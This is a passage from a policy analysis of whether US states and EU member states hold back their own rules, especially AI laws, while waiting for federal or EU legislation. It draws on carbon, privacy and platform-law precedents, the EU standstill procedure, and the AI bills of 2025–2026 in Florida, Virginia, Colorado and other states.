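The recession explains only part of this. The north-eastern scheme started in the middle of it. In November 2010, with unemployment in the state above 12 percent, California voters rejected a ballot measure to suspend the state's climate law until unemployment fell to 5.5 percent. A recession also lowers emissions, which makes a fixed limit cheaper to meet.

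Elections mattered more in some states than in others. New Mexico's environmental board approved a cap-and-trade rule in early November 2010, a few months after the federal bill failed, as one would expect if the state had been waiting for Congress. But on the same day voters elected a governor, Susana Martinez, who opposed the rule. She replaced the board, and the new members repealed the rule. New Jersey left the north-eastern scheme at the end of 2011 under a governor elected in 2009. But Oregon, Washington and Montana also left the western scheme, although they had Democratic governors throughout.

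The schemes that survived had a legal basis before either the recession or the federal bill could stop them. California had passed its climate law in 2006. The north-eastern states had written their rules by 2008 and were earning money from permit auctions, so leaving meant giving up revenue. Most of the western states still had to pass a law, and by 2009 they were trying to do so during a budget crisis.

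The expectation of a federal law may still have done some harm in the West. A governor who put off a difficult vote in 2009 because Congress seemed ready to act would have faced a less willing legislature in 2011, and the delay would have become permanent even after the federal bill failed. The failure of the Washington and Oregon bills fits this explanation, but the states' budget deficits explain it at least as well.

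The prospect of a federal scheme had also encouraged states to take part. In their 2005 agreement, the north-eastern states promised to press for a federal programme that rewarded early movers, and to join it if it was comparable to their own. When the Senate gave up, states that had hoped for such a reward, or for influence over the national design, lost one of their reasons for acting early, which may have hastened the departures. Washington started a cap-and-trade scheme in January 2023, 11 years later than it had first planned.

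### Privacy laws as a counter-case

States have passed general laws on personal data for years while Congress debated bills that would have overridden them. California passed the first in June 2018. By the end of 2024, 19 states had one.

Congress came closest to a national privacy law in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws, and it stalled partly because Californians in Congress feared it would weaken their state's protections. Seven states passed privacy laws in 2023. In April 2024 the leaders of the responsible House and Senate committees released another draft that would have broadly overridden state laws, the American Privacy Rights Act. Nebraska, Maryland, Minnesota and Rhode Island enacted privacy laws between its release and the end of June, when the House committee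 cancelled a vote on it.

The 2024 laws are better evidence than the 2023 laws that states did not wait. The 2022 federal bill looked most promising that summer, when most state legislatures were out of session, and it had stalled before they met again in 2023. States could therefore have paused briefly and then resumed work on the laws they passed that year. In 2024, states voted while the federal draft was under consideration, although their bills were already well advanced when it appeared.

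The number of laws does not indicate whether some states passed weaker laws than they would have if Congress had not taken up the issue. The number also changes for reasons unrelated to Congress. For example, no state passed a general privacy law in 2025, even though no federal privacy bill came close to a vote that year.

Legislating early also took little work, since many states copied much of their text from Virginia's 2021 law, which businesses generally found easier to accept than California's. A company that had built a system for handling customers' requests in Virginia could use most of it in Indiana or Tennessee. Neither legislatures nor companies would therefore lose much if a federal law displaced the state ones.

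### What separates the cases

The calculation for chemicals also applies to a federal law that may never come. Suppose again that a state law costs 100 to pass and is worth 40 a year. If a federal law has a chance q of displacing it at the end of each year, the state law lasts 1/q years on average and is worth 40/q, so the state should act if q is below 0.4. A legislator who put the chance of a federal privacy law at one in five each year would expect a state law to last five years and be worth 200. A city that expected the federal menu rule within a year could expect to gain only 40 by enforcing its own version first.

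Both could be wrong about q. New York City and any states that waited for the EPA relied on official dates that slipped repeatedly. Privacy legislators had seen enough federal bills fail that they did not count on the next one. States and cities therefore seem most likely to hold off on their own rules when a federal rule is officially due soon, and waiting does the most damage when that date is unreliable.

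The cost of 100 also matters only until the state has passed its law. After that, the state gains by keeping the law even if a federal one is likely to replace it soon. That helps explain why the north-eastern carbon scheme continued through the Waxman-Markey debate while the western one was still a plan, and why California did not set aside its privacy law. New York City likewise kept its original calorie rule for menus while it held back the new version.

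States were also more constrained when Congress had already passed a statute. The menu and chemical laws restricted states before federal agencies had written any rules, so a state that doubted the timetable could not simply go ahead. On carbon and privacy, states faced only bills, as they do with most proposals to preempt state AI laws, and could still act on their own estimate of whether those bills would pass. Some states waited anyway, but much of that delay was due to recession, elections and a lack of votes.

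## Can EU member states legislate while an EU rule is being prepared?

US states could still pass their own laws while Congress was debating carbon and privacy bills, but EU member states have less freedom. Once the EU has proposed a rule, a member state may have to delay its own rule on the same matter for a year or more. This duty, called a *standstill*, covers rules on products and online services, which would include many national AI laws. It expires after a fixed period, so a member state that starts early can still legislate long before the EU does.

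### How the standstill works

The duty comes from *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015). A member state must send the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, any draft "technical regulation" while the state can still make substantial changes to it. The term covers bans and compulsory requirements for products, such as tests and labels. It also covers rules aimed specifically at online services normally provided for pay and at the user's request. A general negligence law does not count, even if it affects AI companies. A voluntary agreement can count if a public authority is a party to it, so a government may have to send the Commission a safety pledge that it negotiates with AI developers.

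The state must then wait three months before adopting the rule, although its parliament can go on debating. During this time the Commission and other member states may send comments, which the state must take into account "as far as possible". They may also issue a *detailed opinion*, a formal warning that the draft could obstruct trade within the EU. A detailed opinion extends the total wait to six months for products and four for online services.

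A member state may have to wait longer to adopt a rule when an EU law on the same matter is in preparation. The Commission can extend the wait to 12 months in total by announcing, within the first three months, that it intends to propose such a law. This extension does not apply to rules on online services, a case that NSAI's *EU directive 2015/1535*, a guide from the Irish standards body, marks "not applicable". However, if the Commission has already proposed a law and finds that it covers the matter, the 12-month wait applies to online services too. The wait grows to 18 months if the Council, where national governments vote on EU laws, adopts its first-reading position during those 12 months.

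Suppose a member state drafts a rule requiring safety tests for paid AI chatbots, and another for toys with built-in AI. The Commission receives both drafts on March 1, 2027. How soon the state could adopt each rule depends on how the Commission responds by June 1.

| Response to the draft | Chatbot rule | Toy rule |
|---|---|---|
| None, or comments only | June 1, 2027 | June 1, 2027 |
| Detailed opinion | July 1, 2027 | September 1, 2027 |
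| Commission announces a future proposal | June 1, 2027 | March 1, 2028 |
| Commission finds that an existing proposal covers the matter | March 1, 2028 | March 1, 2028 |
| The same, and the Council adopts its position by March 1, 2028 | September 1, 2028 | September 1, 2028 |

If parliament added a stricter requirement in April 2027, the state would have to notify the draft again and wait another three months. If the Commission withdrew its proposal in January 2028, the longer wait would end at once. It would also end if the EU adopted a law, but that law might rule out the national one.

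The Commission has only three months to impose the 12-month wait. A proposal made on June 15, 2027 would come too late to delay the chatbot rule. A government that expects an EU proposal therefore has a reason to act quickly.

Like US pause preemption, the standstill can expire before the higher authority finishes its work. The Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, and the EU adopted it on June 13, 2024. A member state that notified an AI law on the day of the proposal could have adopted that law a year later, about 26 months before the EU adopted the Act.

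A state can skip the wait if it has urgent reasons arising from serious and unforeseeable circumstances, such as a threat to public health or safety. For online services, these reasons can include protecting children. It may be hard to call an AI accident unforeseeable if experts had warned of it for years.

### What courts do with a rule that skipped the procedure

National courts must refuse to enforce a technical regulation that the state never notified. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, established this in 1996 in *CIA Security*, a dispute between Belgian alarm companies over whether a burglar alarm needed official approval. A European Commission guide to the notification procedure says companies and individuals can invoke this "inapplicability". An AI developer facing a fine under an unnotified rule would therefore have a strong defence, even if the rule was sensible.

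National courts must also disregard a rule that a member state notified but adopted before the standstill ended. In 1998 Italy notified a draft law on olive oil labels, and the Commission replied that it was preparing EU rules on the subject. Italy passed its law anyway, during the 12-month standstill. A customer then refused to pay Unilever for a delivery of olive oil because the labels did not comply with the new law. In *Unilever Italia* (2000), the Court of Justice held that the Italian court had to disregard that law, even though the dispute was between two private companies.

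The defence has limits. In *Lemmens* (1998), a Dutch driver accused of drunk driving argued that the Netherlands had never notified its rules on breath-testing devices. The Court held that prosecutors could still use the test result, because using it did not restrict trade in the devices.

### The duty not to undermine a directive

Member states have another duty once the EU has adopted a directive. A regulation applies directly, but a directive sets a result and gives member states time to *transpose* it, which means passing national laws that achieve the result. During this time, member states must not adopt measures that could "seriously" compromise that result, according to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-129/96* (1997), the Court of Justice's press release on the *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* ruling.

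The case concerned hazardous waste in the Belgian region of Wallonia. Van Calster (2000) recounts in *Judgment of the Court of 18 December 1997 in Case C-129/96* that an environmental association asked Belgium's highest administrative court to annul a regional order of April 1992. The order required permits for hazardous waste facilities but exempted those that were part of an industrial production process. The EU directive contained no such general exemption, but Belgium had until April 1993 to transpose it.

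The Court of Justice held that Belgium did not have to comply with the directive before its deadline. It left the Belgian court to decide whether the order would seriously compromise the result the directive required, taking into account whether the region meant the order to be permanent. A temporary measure, or one step in a gradual transposition, could differ from the directive without breaching the duty not to compromise that result.

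The ruling therefore does little to discourage interim safety measures. Suppose a directive required outside testing of AI models from 2029. A country could require companies to publish their own test results until then, but it would risk breaching the duty if it exempted existing developers from testing for ten years.

### Platform laws before the Digital Services Act

Germany, Austria and France passed laws on illegal online content before the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applied. The Commission proposed the DSA on December 15, 2020, and the EU adopted it in October 2022. It applied to the largest platforms from August 2023 and to the rest from February 17, 2024.

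Germany passed its Network Enforcement Act well before the EU proposed a rule on the subject. The act required large social networks to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Germany notified the Commission of the draft in March 2017. The Commission did not extend the three-month standstill, and parliament passed the law on June 30, just after the standstill ended.

Austria notified a similar law in September 2020, when the Commission was already drafting the DSA. The Commission sent comments but no detailed opinion. Parliament's lower house passed the law on December 10, about a week after the standstill ended and five days before the Commission published its proposal. By then, the Commission could no longer impose the 12-month wait.

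France acted after the proposal. According to Global Trade Alert, France's constitutional court had struck down the takedown deadlines in a 2020 law over free speech and proportionality. The government tried again with a broader bill, which it notified to the European Commission on March 12, 2021. The Commission's record of that notification, *Loi confortant le respect des principes de la République* (2021), lists June 14 as the end of the standstill. But the Senate amended the bill in April, so France withdrew the notification and submitted a new one on May 21. Three months later was August 21, and the law is dated August 24.

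Since the DSA proposal already existed, the Commission could have tried to hold the French provisions back until May 2022, but it seems to have chosen a milder response. World Politics Review's *The EU’s Push to Regulate ‘Big Tech’ Platforms Is Already Getting Messy* describes a 12-page rebuke, in the form of "observations", in which the Commission warned that the law threatened the single market in digital services. The observations did not require France to wait, and it went ahead.

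#### An interim law with an end date

The French provisions are a rare example of an interim measure that lawmakers designed to expire. In the second notification, the European Commission's *Draft law reinforcing compliance with the principles of the Republic* (2021), the French government justified the urgency by citing recent terrorist attacks. It said the approach matched the draft DSA, and that the law would apply until the DSA replaced it, or until December 31, 2023 at the latest.

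France's *Law No. 2021-1109 of 24 August 2021* required large platforms to explain how they moderated content, process complaints promptly and let users appeal. The largest also had to assess the risks their services posed each year and take steps to reduce them. The regulator could fine a company up to €20 million or 6 percent of its annual turnover, whichever was higher.

By copying the draft DSA, France reduced the work that companies might have to redo. In the earlier model of compliance costs, this lowered s, the share of the cost a company has to spend again if the final rule differs. Because the provisions had an expiry date, France would not need a new vote to remove them. But even a temporary law adds to the differences between national markets, and companies may have to adjust twice within a few years.

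The enacted text contained only the fixed date, which was slightly too early. The DSA did not apply to smaller platforms until 47 days after the French provisions expired. During that time, neither law applied to platforms that were large enough in France to fall under the national law but too small for the EU's list of the largest platforms. France could have avoided the gap by having its provisions expire for each platform when the DSA began to apply to it.

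#### Courts restricted the laws more than the standstill did

The main obstacle to these laws was the country-of-origin principle in a directive from 2000, under which an online service is regulated mainly by the member state where it is based. Google, Meta and TikTok, which have their EU bases in Ireland, challenged Austria's law. On November 9, 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *Google Ireland* that a member state cannot impose general duties on a whole category of online services based elsewhere in the EU. The state can act only against particular services, under strict conditions.

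A Cologne court had already used the same principle in March 2022, when it provisionally blocked Germany from making Google and Meta report suspected crimes to the police. The French provisions had the same weakness, because they applied to platforms wherever they were based. The Dutch law firm Brinkhof's *Weekend Edition 198* (2024) cites Commission opinions that raised similar objections to later German, Hungarian and Italian drafts. National AI rules could face this problem too, since OpenAI and Anthropic serve European customers through Irish companies.

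Austria repealed its law when the DSA became fully applicable in February 2024, and Germany repealed most of its law that May. None of the three countries had waited for the EU, though two of them knew that EU rules were on the way. This is only weak evidence against a general freeze, because these countries are well known because they legislated. Finding out how many others shelved similar plans would require searching bills that governments never notified.

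The Commission was firmer with France once the DSA was law. In October 2023 it issued a detailed opinion on a new French bill to regulate the digital space. The French government replied that parliament was still examining the text, and France enacted a revised version in May 2024.

France tested the limits again in 2026 with a bill to keep children under 15 off social media. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *EU opinion on French social-media law separates age rules, platform obligations* that the Commission would let France regulate children's access, but not create separate national duties for platforms on age verification or parental consent. Days later, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that an EU proposal would follow in the second half of the year. The DSA constrained France's bill, but the announcement alone could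 not impose a 12-month wait under the standstill rules, because the bill concerned online services.

### What the AI Act leaves to member states

The AI Act is a regulation, so member states cannot simply write their own version of it. Zenner, in *The EU AI Act*, lists what the Act leaves to them. They may give workers stronger protection when employers use AI and set stricter limits on identifying people from recorded footage with facial recognition and similar tools. They decide whether to let their police use such tools in real time, within the Act's limits. They must also appoint supervisors, set penalties and provide at least one *sandbox*, a scheme in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's oversight.

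Outside these areas, lawyers disagree about how far the Act prevents member states from adopting stricter rules. Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* describes it as maximum harmonisation, which would bar stricter national rules on anything it covers. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, agrees that the choice of a regulation suggests maximum harmonisation, but notes that the Act leaves member states so much discretion that it may not be a pure example.

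Italy tested these limits with the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU. Its government introduced a bill in spring 2024, before the EU had finished adopting the AI Act, and notified it on August 2, the day after the Act entered into force. The Commission issued a detailed opinion that November. The standstill itself did not delay the bill, because the four-month wait ended in December and the Senate did not vote until March 2025. Parliament gave its final approval in September, and the law took effect on October 10.

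The opinion had much more effect on what the law required. *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (Agrati, 2025) compares the original bill with the later versions. The bill would have required broadcasts containing AI-generated material to show a visible mark at the beginning and end with the letters "IA", the Italian abbreviation for AI. The Commission objected that the AI Act already dealt with labelling, and the Senate deleted the article. The Senate also dropped a duty to tell patients how a medical AI system reached its decisions, leaving only a right to know that doctors were using AI.

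It is less certain that the Commission caused the change for patients. Burelli and Agrati, relying on a parliamentary record, say the Commission's opinion covered only two provisions, the labels and a preference for data centres in Italy. Hogan Lovells says it also covered patients' rights, the use of AI by professionals and judges, and penalties. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* also cites a point outside those two provisions, which suggests that the broader account is right.

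A clause in Italy's final law rules out obligations beyond those in the AI Act. Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law* attributes the clause to the Commission's scrutiny. The Act is therefore an upper limit under Italy's own law, however the lawyers' dispute is resolved.

Italy gave way only in part. It kept the preference for Italian data centres in a weaker form, under which public bodies "may" favour them. Cleary Gottlieb notes that Italy also kept government agencies as AI supervisors, although the Commission had stressed that supervisors should be independent. The final law contains some substantial rules of its own, including a new crime of spreading harmful deepfakes and a rule that children under 14 need parental consent to use AI.

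Some critics think Italy should have waited. Burelli (2026), in *Commento all’art. 1*, points out that the Italian law took effect before most of the AI Act applied, and before the Commission had written many of the detailed rules needed to implement the Act. Agrati warns that such a law could be out of date from the start, and that officials might follow it even where it conflicts with the Act.

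But waiting also left a gap. When the Italian law took effect, the AI Act's duties on labelling and on high-risk uses such as hiring were not due to apply for another ten months, and the EU later postponed the high-risk duties. The deleted article could have covered part of the wait for the labelling duties. Its removal fits the definition of a freeze, since Italy dropped an interim measure because of a binding framework that did not yet apply. However, Italy dropped it because of a legal objection and the threat of a court case, not to wait and learn more. An expiry date like the French one would have removed the overlap once the EU's duties began, but it would not have answered the objection that Italy was regulating a matter the EU had already settled. It is unclear whether a court would have accepted even a temporary version.

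## Did US states shelve AI bills because they expected a federal law?

US states face no equivalent of the EU's standstill while Congress works on AI. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law displacing state AI laws, so the states that held back did so by choice. Federal plans changed several times in 2025 and 2026, so a legislator who shelved a bill in February 2026 was reacting to different plans from one who did so in June.

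### What Congress and the White House proposed

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to adopt. Negotiators cut the period to five years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

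According to LawAI, a legal research group, the moratorium would have replaced nearly all AI-specific state laws with "essentially nothing". A state that expected the moratorium to pass had a reason not to legislate, because its law would soon be unenforceable, but it had no federal safeguard to wait for.

In his executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump promised a national standard, but also threatened to sue states that had "onerous" AI laws and to withhold broadband money from them. The threat to withhold money covered only "non-deployment" funds, which Cardinal News (2026), a Virginia news site, describes as the money left over after a state has paid for its internet connections. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for identifying the onerous laws, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Legislators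 who met that winter therefore knew that their states might be penalized, but not for which laws.

The White House published its recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on March 20, 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). They came too late to influence many state decisions. A Virginia committee had already put off several AI bills in February, and Florida's regular session was due to end on March 13. In late April, Cardinal News reported that nobody had yet introduced a bill in Congress based on the recommendations. Senator Marsha Blackburn had circulated a draft, and Representative Jay Obernolte was still writing one. State legislators who wanted to wait for the federal rule therefore had no agreed text to read during most of their 2026 sessions.

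Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft on June 4 as the Great American AI Act. It would have barred state laws about model development for three years, including those already in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" three state laws on frontier developers (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) and preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the draft made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, likewise concludes that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws.

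Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have replaced the state duties with federal ones. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed outside auditors. The draft's prospects were uncertain from the start. Safety groups opposed the preemption, and the technology trade group NetChoice had concerns about the audits. The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

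The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan formally introduced on July 23, left more to the states. Obernolte's office still promoted it as a uniform national standard (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But according to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would preempt state laws only on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect minors from it. Trahan's office later said this change had won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

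The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in those areas. A state could not safely assume that legislating before Congress would protect its law. Although the word "new" might seem to exempt earlier laws, the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the summary.

In September, Reuters reported that three senators were negotiating a separate bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. One of them, Ted Cruz, had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess.

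Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027, though any bill they pass will need President Trump's signature. On November 19, Trahan announced that the FRONTIER Act would become a floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. The same day, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which its lead sponsor called "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Neither group had released a full text by the end of the month.

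The move towards a floor matters more to a state than whether Congress acts. Suppose again that a state law costs 100 to pass and is worth 40 a year until a federal law displaces it. If there is an even chance each year that Congress will pass a ceiling, the state law is worth 80 on average, so the state should not pass it. Now suppose Congress is just as likely to act, but there is only a one in five chance that its law would displace stricter state rules. The yearly risk of displacement falls to 10 percent, and the state law is worth 400. (The true gain would be smaller if the federal law provided much of the same protection.) A state could therefore become more confident that a federal law was coming and still have less reason to wait for it.

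### Florida waits for Congress

The Florida House came closest to announcing a freeze. On April 28, as the House turned away Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill for the second time, Speaker Daniel Perez told reporters of a "hope and expectation" that the federal government would pass something. If it did not, he said, the state would have to act. He also indicated that the next speaker, Sam Garrison, would then take up the issue, according to the Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom*. This is more specific than most political excuses because Perez named what would end the wait and who would act.

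But the House also declined to pass another of the governor's priorities that day, a bill to widen exemptions from school vaccination. That bill had nothing to do with any expected federal law. Perez felt "uncomfortable" about loosening requirements that had worked for decades. Both bills had passed the state Senate in the regular session and stalled in the House, and Perez and DeSantis were in an open feud. Perez may have had a separate, sincere objection to each bill, but the failure of both is one more sign that the AI bill would have struggled even without the prospect of a federal law.

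Perez also cited the president's executive order. MultiState lists Florida and Utah as states where the White House put direct political pressure on Republican allies. A Republican speaker who gave in to that pressure could truthfully say that Washington should handle AI, even if they did not expect Congress to do so soon.

It was reasonable to think that Congress might act on chatbots, the main subject of Florida's bill. The bill would have barred minors from using companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, and required chatbots to disclose repeatedly that they are not human. The Future of Privacy Forum counted five major federal proposals on chatbots by June. One of them, the GUARD Act, would also have banned companion chatbots for minors, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously that spring.

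The broader federal bills gave Florida much less reason to wait. The June draft would have preserved state laws on how companies offer and use AI, and the FRONTIER Act expressly preserved laws protecting minors. Florida could therefore have passed most of its chatbot rules with little risk that either bill would override them. The Future of Privacy Forum saw some risk that the June draft would override chatbot laws that required changes to a model's training or testing before release. But the House could not have known this in April, when the best-known precedent was still the 2025 moratorium, which would have covered almost everything.

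Other Florida officials did not wait. Attorney General James Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. In September, he proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products people use to commit crimes (FOX 35 Orlando, *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*, 2026).

Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan reported that Garrison called for urgency in November. This fits the condition Perez had set, since Congress had still not passed a law. But a federal law did not look clearly less likely in November than in April, when Obernolte was still drafting. If the Florida House had been holding back only because it expected Congress to act, it would have had about as much reason to wait as before. By November, though, the House had a new speaker who was more worried about the technology, and the feud between Perez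 and DeSantis was no longer an obstacle.

Of the three states, Florida offers the strongest evidence of a freeze. The House postponed a specific measure, gave an expected federal law as the reason, and returned to the subject when the law did not come. Whether the expectation was decisive is much less clear. More likely, it gave the House a respectable reason to postpone a bill that its leader already had other reasons to block. Either way, Florida cannot now have the chatbot rules before 2027.

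### Virginia protects its broadband money

Virginia's legislature also put off most of its AI bills, but loyalty to a Republican president cannot explain it, because Democrats held the governorship and chaired the committee that stopped most of the bills. According to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026), the committee's chair, Cliff Hayes, said an AI bill could advance only if it did not conflict with the state's data protection law, significantly affect the budget, or clash with the executive order that threatened broadband funding.

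The committee postponed bills to restrict companion chatbots, protect minors from harmful conversations with chatbots, and make health insurers disclose their use of AI in deciding claims. The sponsors mainly blamed the executive order. WHRO's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) reported that Hayes also turned one of his own bills, which would have certified trusted AI providers, into a study, and said that $1.48 billion was at stake.

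That figure was Virginia's whole allocation from the broadband programme, and the order put at risk only what was left after the state had paid for connections. In a committee hearing in February, Hayes gave a smaller figure, more than $800 million. Even a small risk to that much money could outweigh the case for a single bill. If a chatbot law had a 1 percent chance of costing Virginia $800 million, the expected cost would be $8 million, before counting the law's benefits.

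The threat may also do more to deter a state's first strict AI law than its second. If the Commerce Department is going to withhold a state's money because of one law, the state risks little more by passing another like it. That might help explain why states that already had prominent AI laws kept passing them while Virginia held back, although the administration could have tried to bargain with states over each new law.

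Virginia's legislators could not tell which bills were safe under the order. Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored one of the chatbot bills, thought hers probably was because the order allowed states to legislate on child safety. But the White House had warned Utah about another child safety bill, and Virginia's committee postponed Maldonado's. The Commerce Department had not yet said which laws it considered onerous, so even legislators who thought the threat was weak would have had reason to wait. They would have been waiting for information about a penalty, though, rather than for a federal AI law.

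Hayes, the chair, argued that states needed to act because the federal government had not put forward a plan. If states had been holding the bills back because they expected a federal law, Hayes would probably have argued that they should wait for it.

Besides the concern about money, Hayes called many of the bills premature and technically unsound, and saw a benefit in watching other states first. Saddam Azlan Salim, who sponsored the health insurance bill, thought colleagues were using the executive order as a "smoke screen" for excessive caution. Salim did not believe the bill would have cost the state any money, and said Virginia could have sued if it had. Tara Durant, a Republican whose chatbot bill also stalled, objected that children could not wait another day.

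The measures the legislature did pass were mostly cheap and easy to reverse. It created an AI safety advisory board, ordered a study of AI in universities and asked the state education department to develop guidance for schools. The sponsor of the school measure, Sam Rasoul, had wanted a mandate but was trying not to "encroach" on the executive order. The legislature also took up a bill to license independent organisations that would verify the safety of AI systems, but passed it as an instruction to study the idea. Like the coal plants that bought cleaner coal instead of scrubbers, Virginia kept working on the problem but avoided steps it might regret.

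Virginia postponed and weakened interim measures mainly because of a financial threat and doubts about the bills, so its case is not a freeze in the strict sense. The postponed bills can return in the 2027 session, and Hayes has promised new rules by then, focused on young people's use of chatbots.

### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado had the most to lose from a retreat, because it had already passed a broad AI law. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. It covered AI used in important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The act would have required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The companies using the systems would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's likely impact.

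The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Polis had signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before then. Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they only delayed the law to June 30, 2026. A working group that included legislators and the governor's office published a new proposal on March 17, 2026, and legislators introduced a replacement bill, SB 189, on May 1. The House passed it eight days later, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog. Polis signed it on May 14, less than seven weeks before the original law would have taken effect.

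The replacement dropped the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), from January 1, 2027, companies must instead tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, explain decisions that go against them, and let them correct their data and request a human review. The privacy advocacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that many companies likely to use such systems are exempt from these requirements.

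The federal government did put pressure on Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original law in April 2026, arguing that parts of it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. SB 189 removed many of the provisions that xAI had challenged. But the governor's doubts dated from 2024, and the working group had published its proposal before xAI sued, so the lawsuit could at most have sped up the change.

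There is even less evidence that Colorado was waiting for a federal law. Polis had supported the ten-year moratorium, while Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was among the 40 who opposed it. The legislature delayed the state's law in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium, when any pressure for delay from that proposal should have eased. The replacement law's start date does not depend on action by Congress. Colorado weakened an interim measure, but mainly because of disagreements within the state that began before the federal proposals.

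#### What happened to companies that had prepared

Colorado's changes show how a company can lose money by preparing early for a law that has already passed. Suppose a lender spent 100 to be ready for February 2026: 60 on a risk-management programme and impact assessments, and 40 on listing its AI systems, drafting notices and setting up records and appeals. Colorado no longer requires the programme or the assessments, so a lender that did nothing until May 2026 would need to spend only about 40.

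The early lender may still benefit from its spending. Existing discrimination laws apply to decisions made with AI, and an impact assessment might help the lender find a discriminatory system before a customer sues. The lender could also use the assessments in another state or country that requires them. Either benefit would reduce its loss to less than 60, but it would still have paid for work that its more cautious rival avoided.

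Most of the other 40 remains useful. The replacement law still requires notices and three years of records, and a company cannot comply without knowing which of its systems influence important decisions. Consumer Finance Monitor advised companies to start listing these systems without waiting for the attorney general's detailed rules. As with AI test records, the early work was worth doing except where it was specific to the 2024 law.

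Some companies that reasonably did nothing to comply with the 2024 law now have to prepare, because SB 189 removed the law's conditional exemptions for certain federally regulated companies. They had about seven and a half months between the signing and the new start date. The attorney general has until that date to finish the detailed rules, so the companies might not get final instructions until just before they have to comply.

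Until 2030, the new law reduces the penalty for being late by giving companies 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act against them. This is fair to companies that receive the rules at the last minute, but it also weakens their reason to start early. The start date had already moved twice, first by about five months and then by another six, so companies could reasonably give less weight to the next date a legislature sets, even if they expect the law itself to survive.

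### The states that went ahead

Several states passed substantial AI laws while the federal proposals were pending. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, after the Senate rejected the moratorium. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, about a week after the president's executive order. In May 2026, the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, saying it would contribute to a "fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it. Legislatures in the Pacific Northwest also passed laws on companion chatbots, the subject that Florida and Virginia had put off.

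Illinois provides the strongest evidence against a general freeze. Its legislature had passed SB 315 shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, but the governor had not yet signed it. Trahan's office named the bill among the laws that the draft would displace. Illinois enacted it anyway, and by October it was one of the three state frontier laws compared in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Because the legislature had already passed the bill, though, the governor risked less by signing it than a legislator would have by starting a new one.

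These laws did not become weaker as the prospect of federal preemption became more concrete. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, while the New York and Illinois laws give them 72 hours. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million in California, compared with $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors.

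All three laws are still fairly modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which covers developments up to June, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while those closer to existing industry practice had become law. Expecting a federal law could have led legislators to choose weak measures that companies would not fight hard to override. But industry opposition and doubts about strict rules were already enough to stop strict bills before Congress took up the moratorium. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a frontier bill much stricter than these three laws, in September 2024.

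The federal drafts also suggest that states that legislated early gained influence. The June draft closely followed the state frontier laws on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, and it adopted the 15-day deadline from SB 53. Even if Congress displaces these laws, the states that wrote them will have shaped the replacement, a chance that states that waited gave up.

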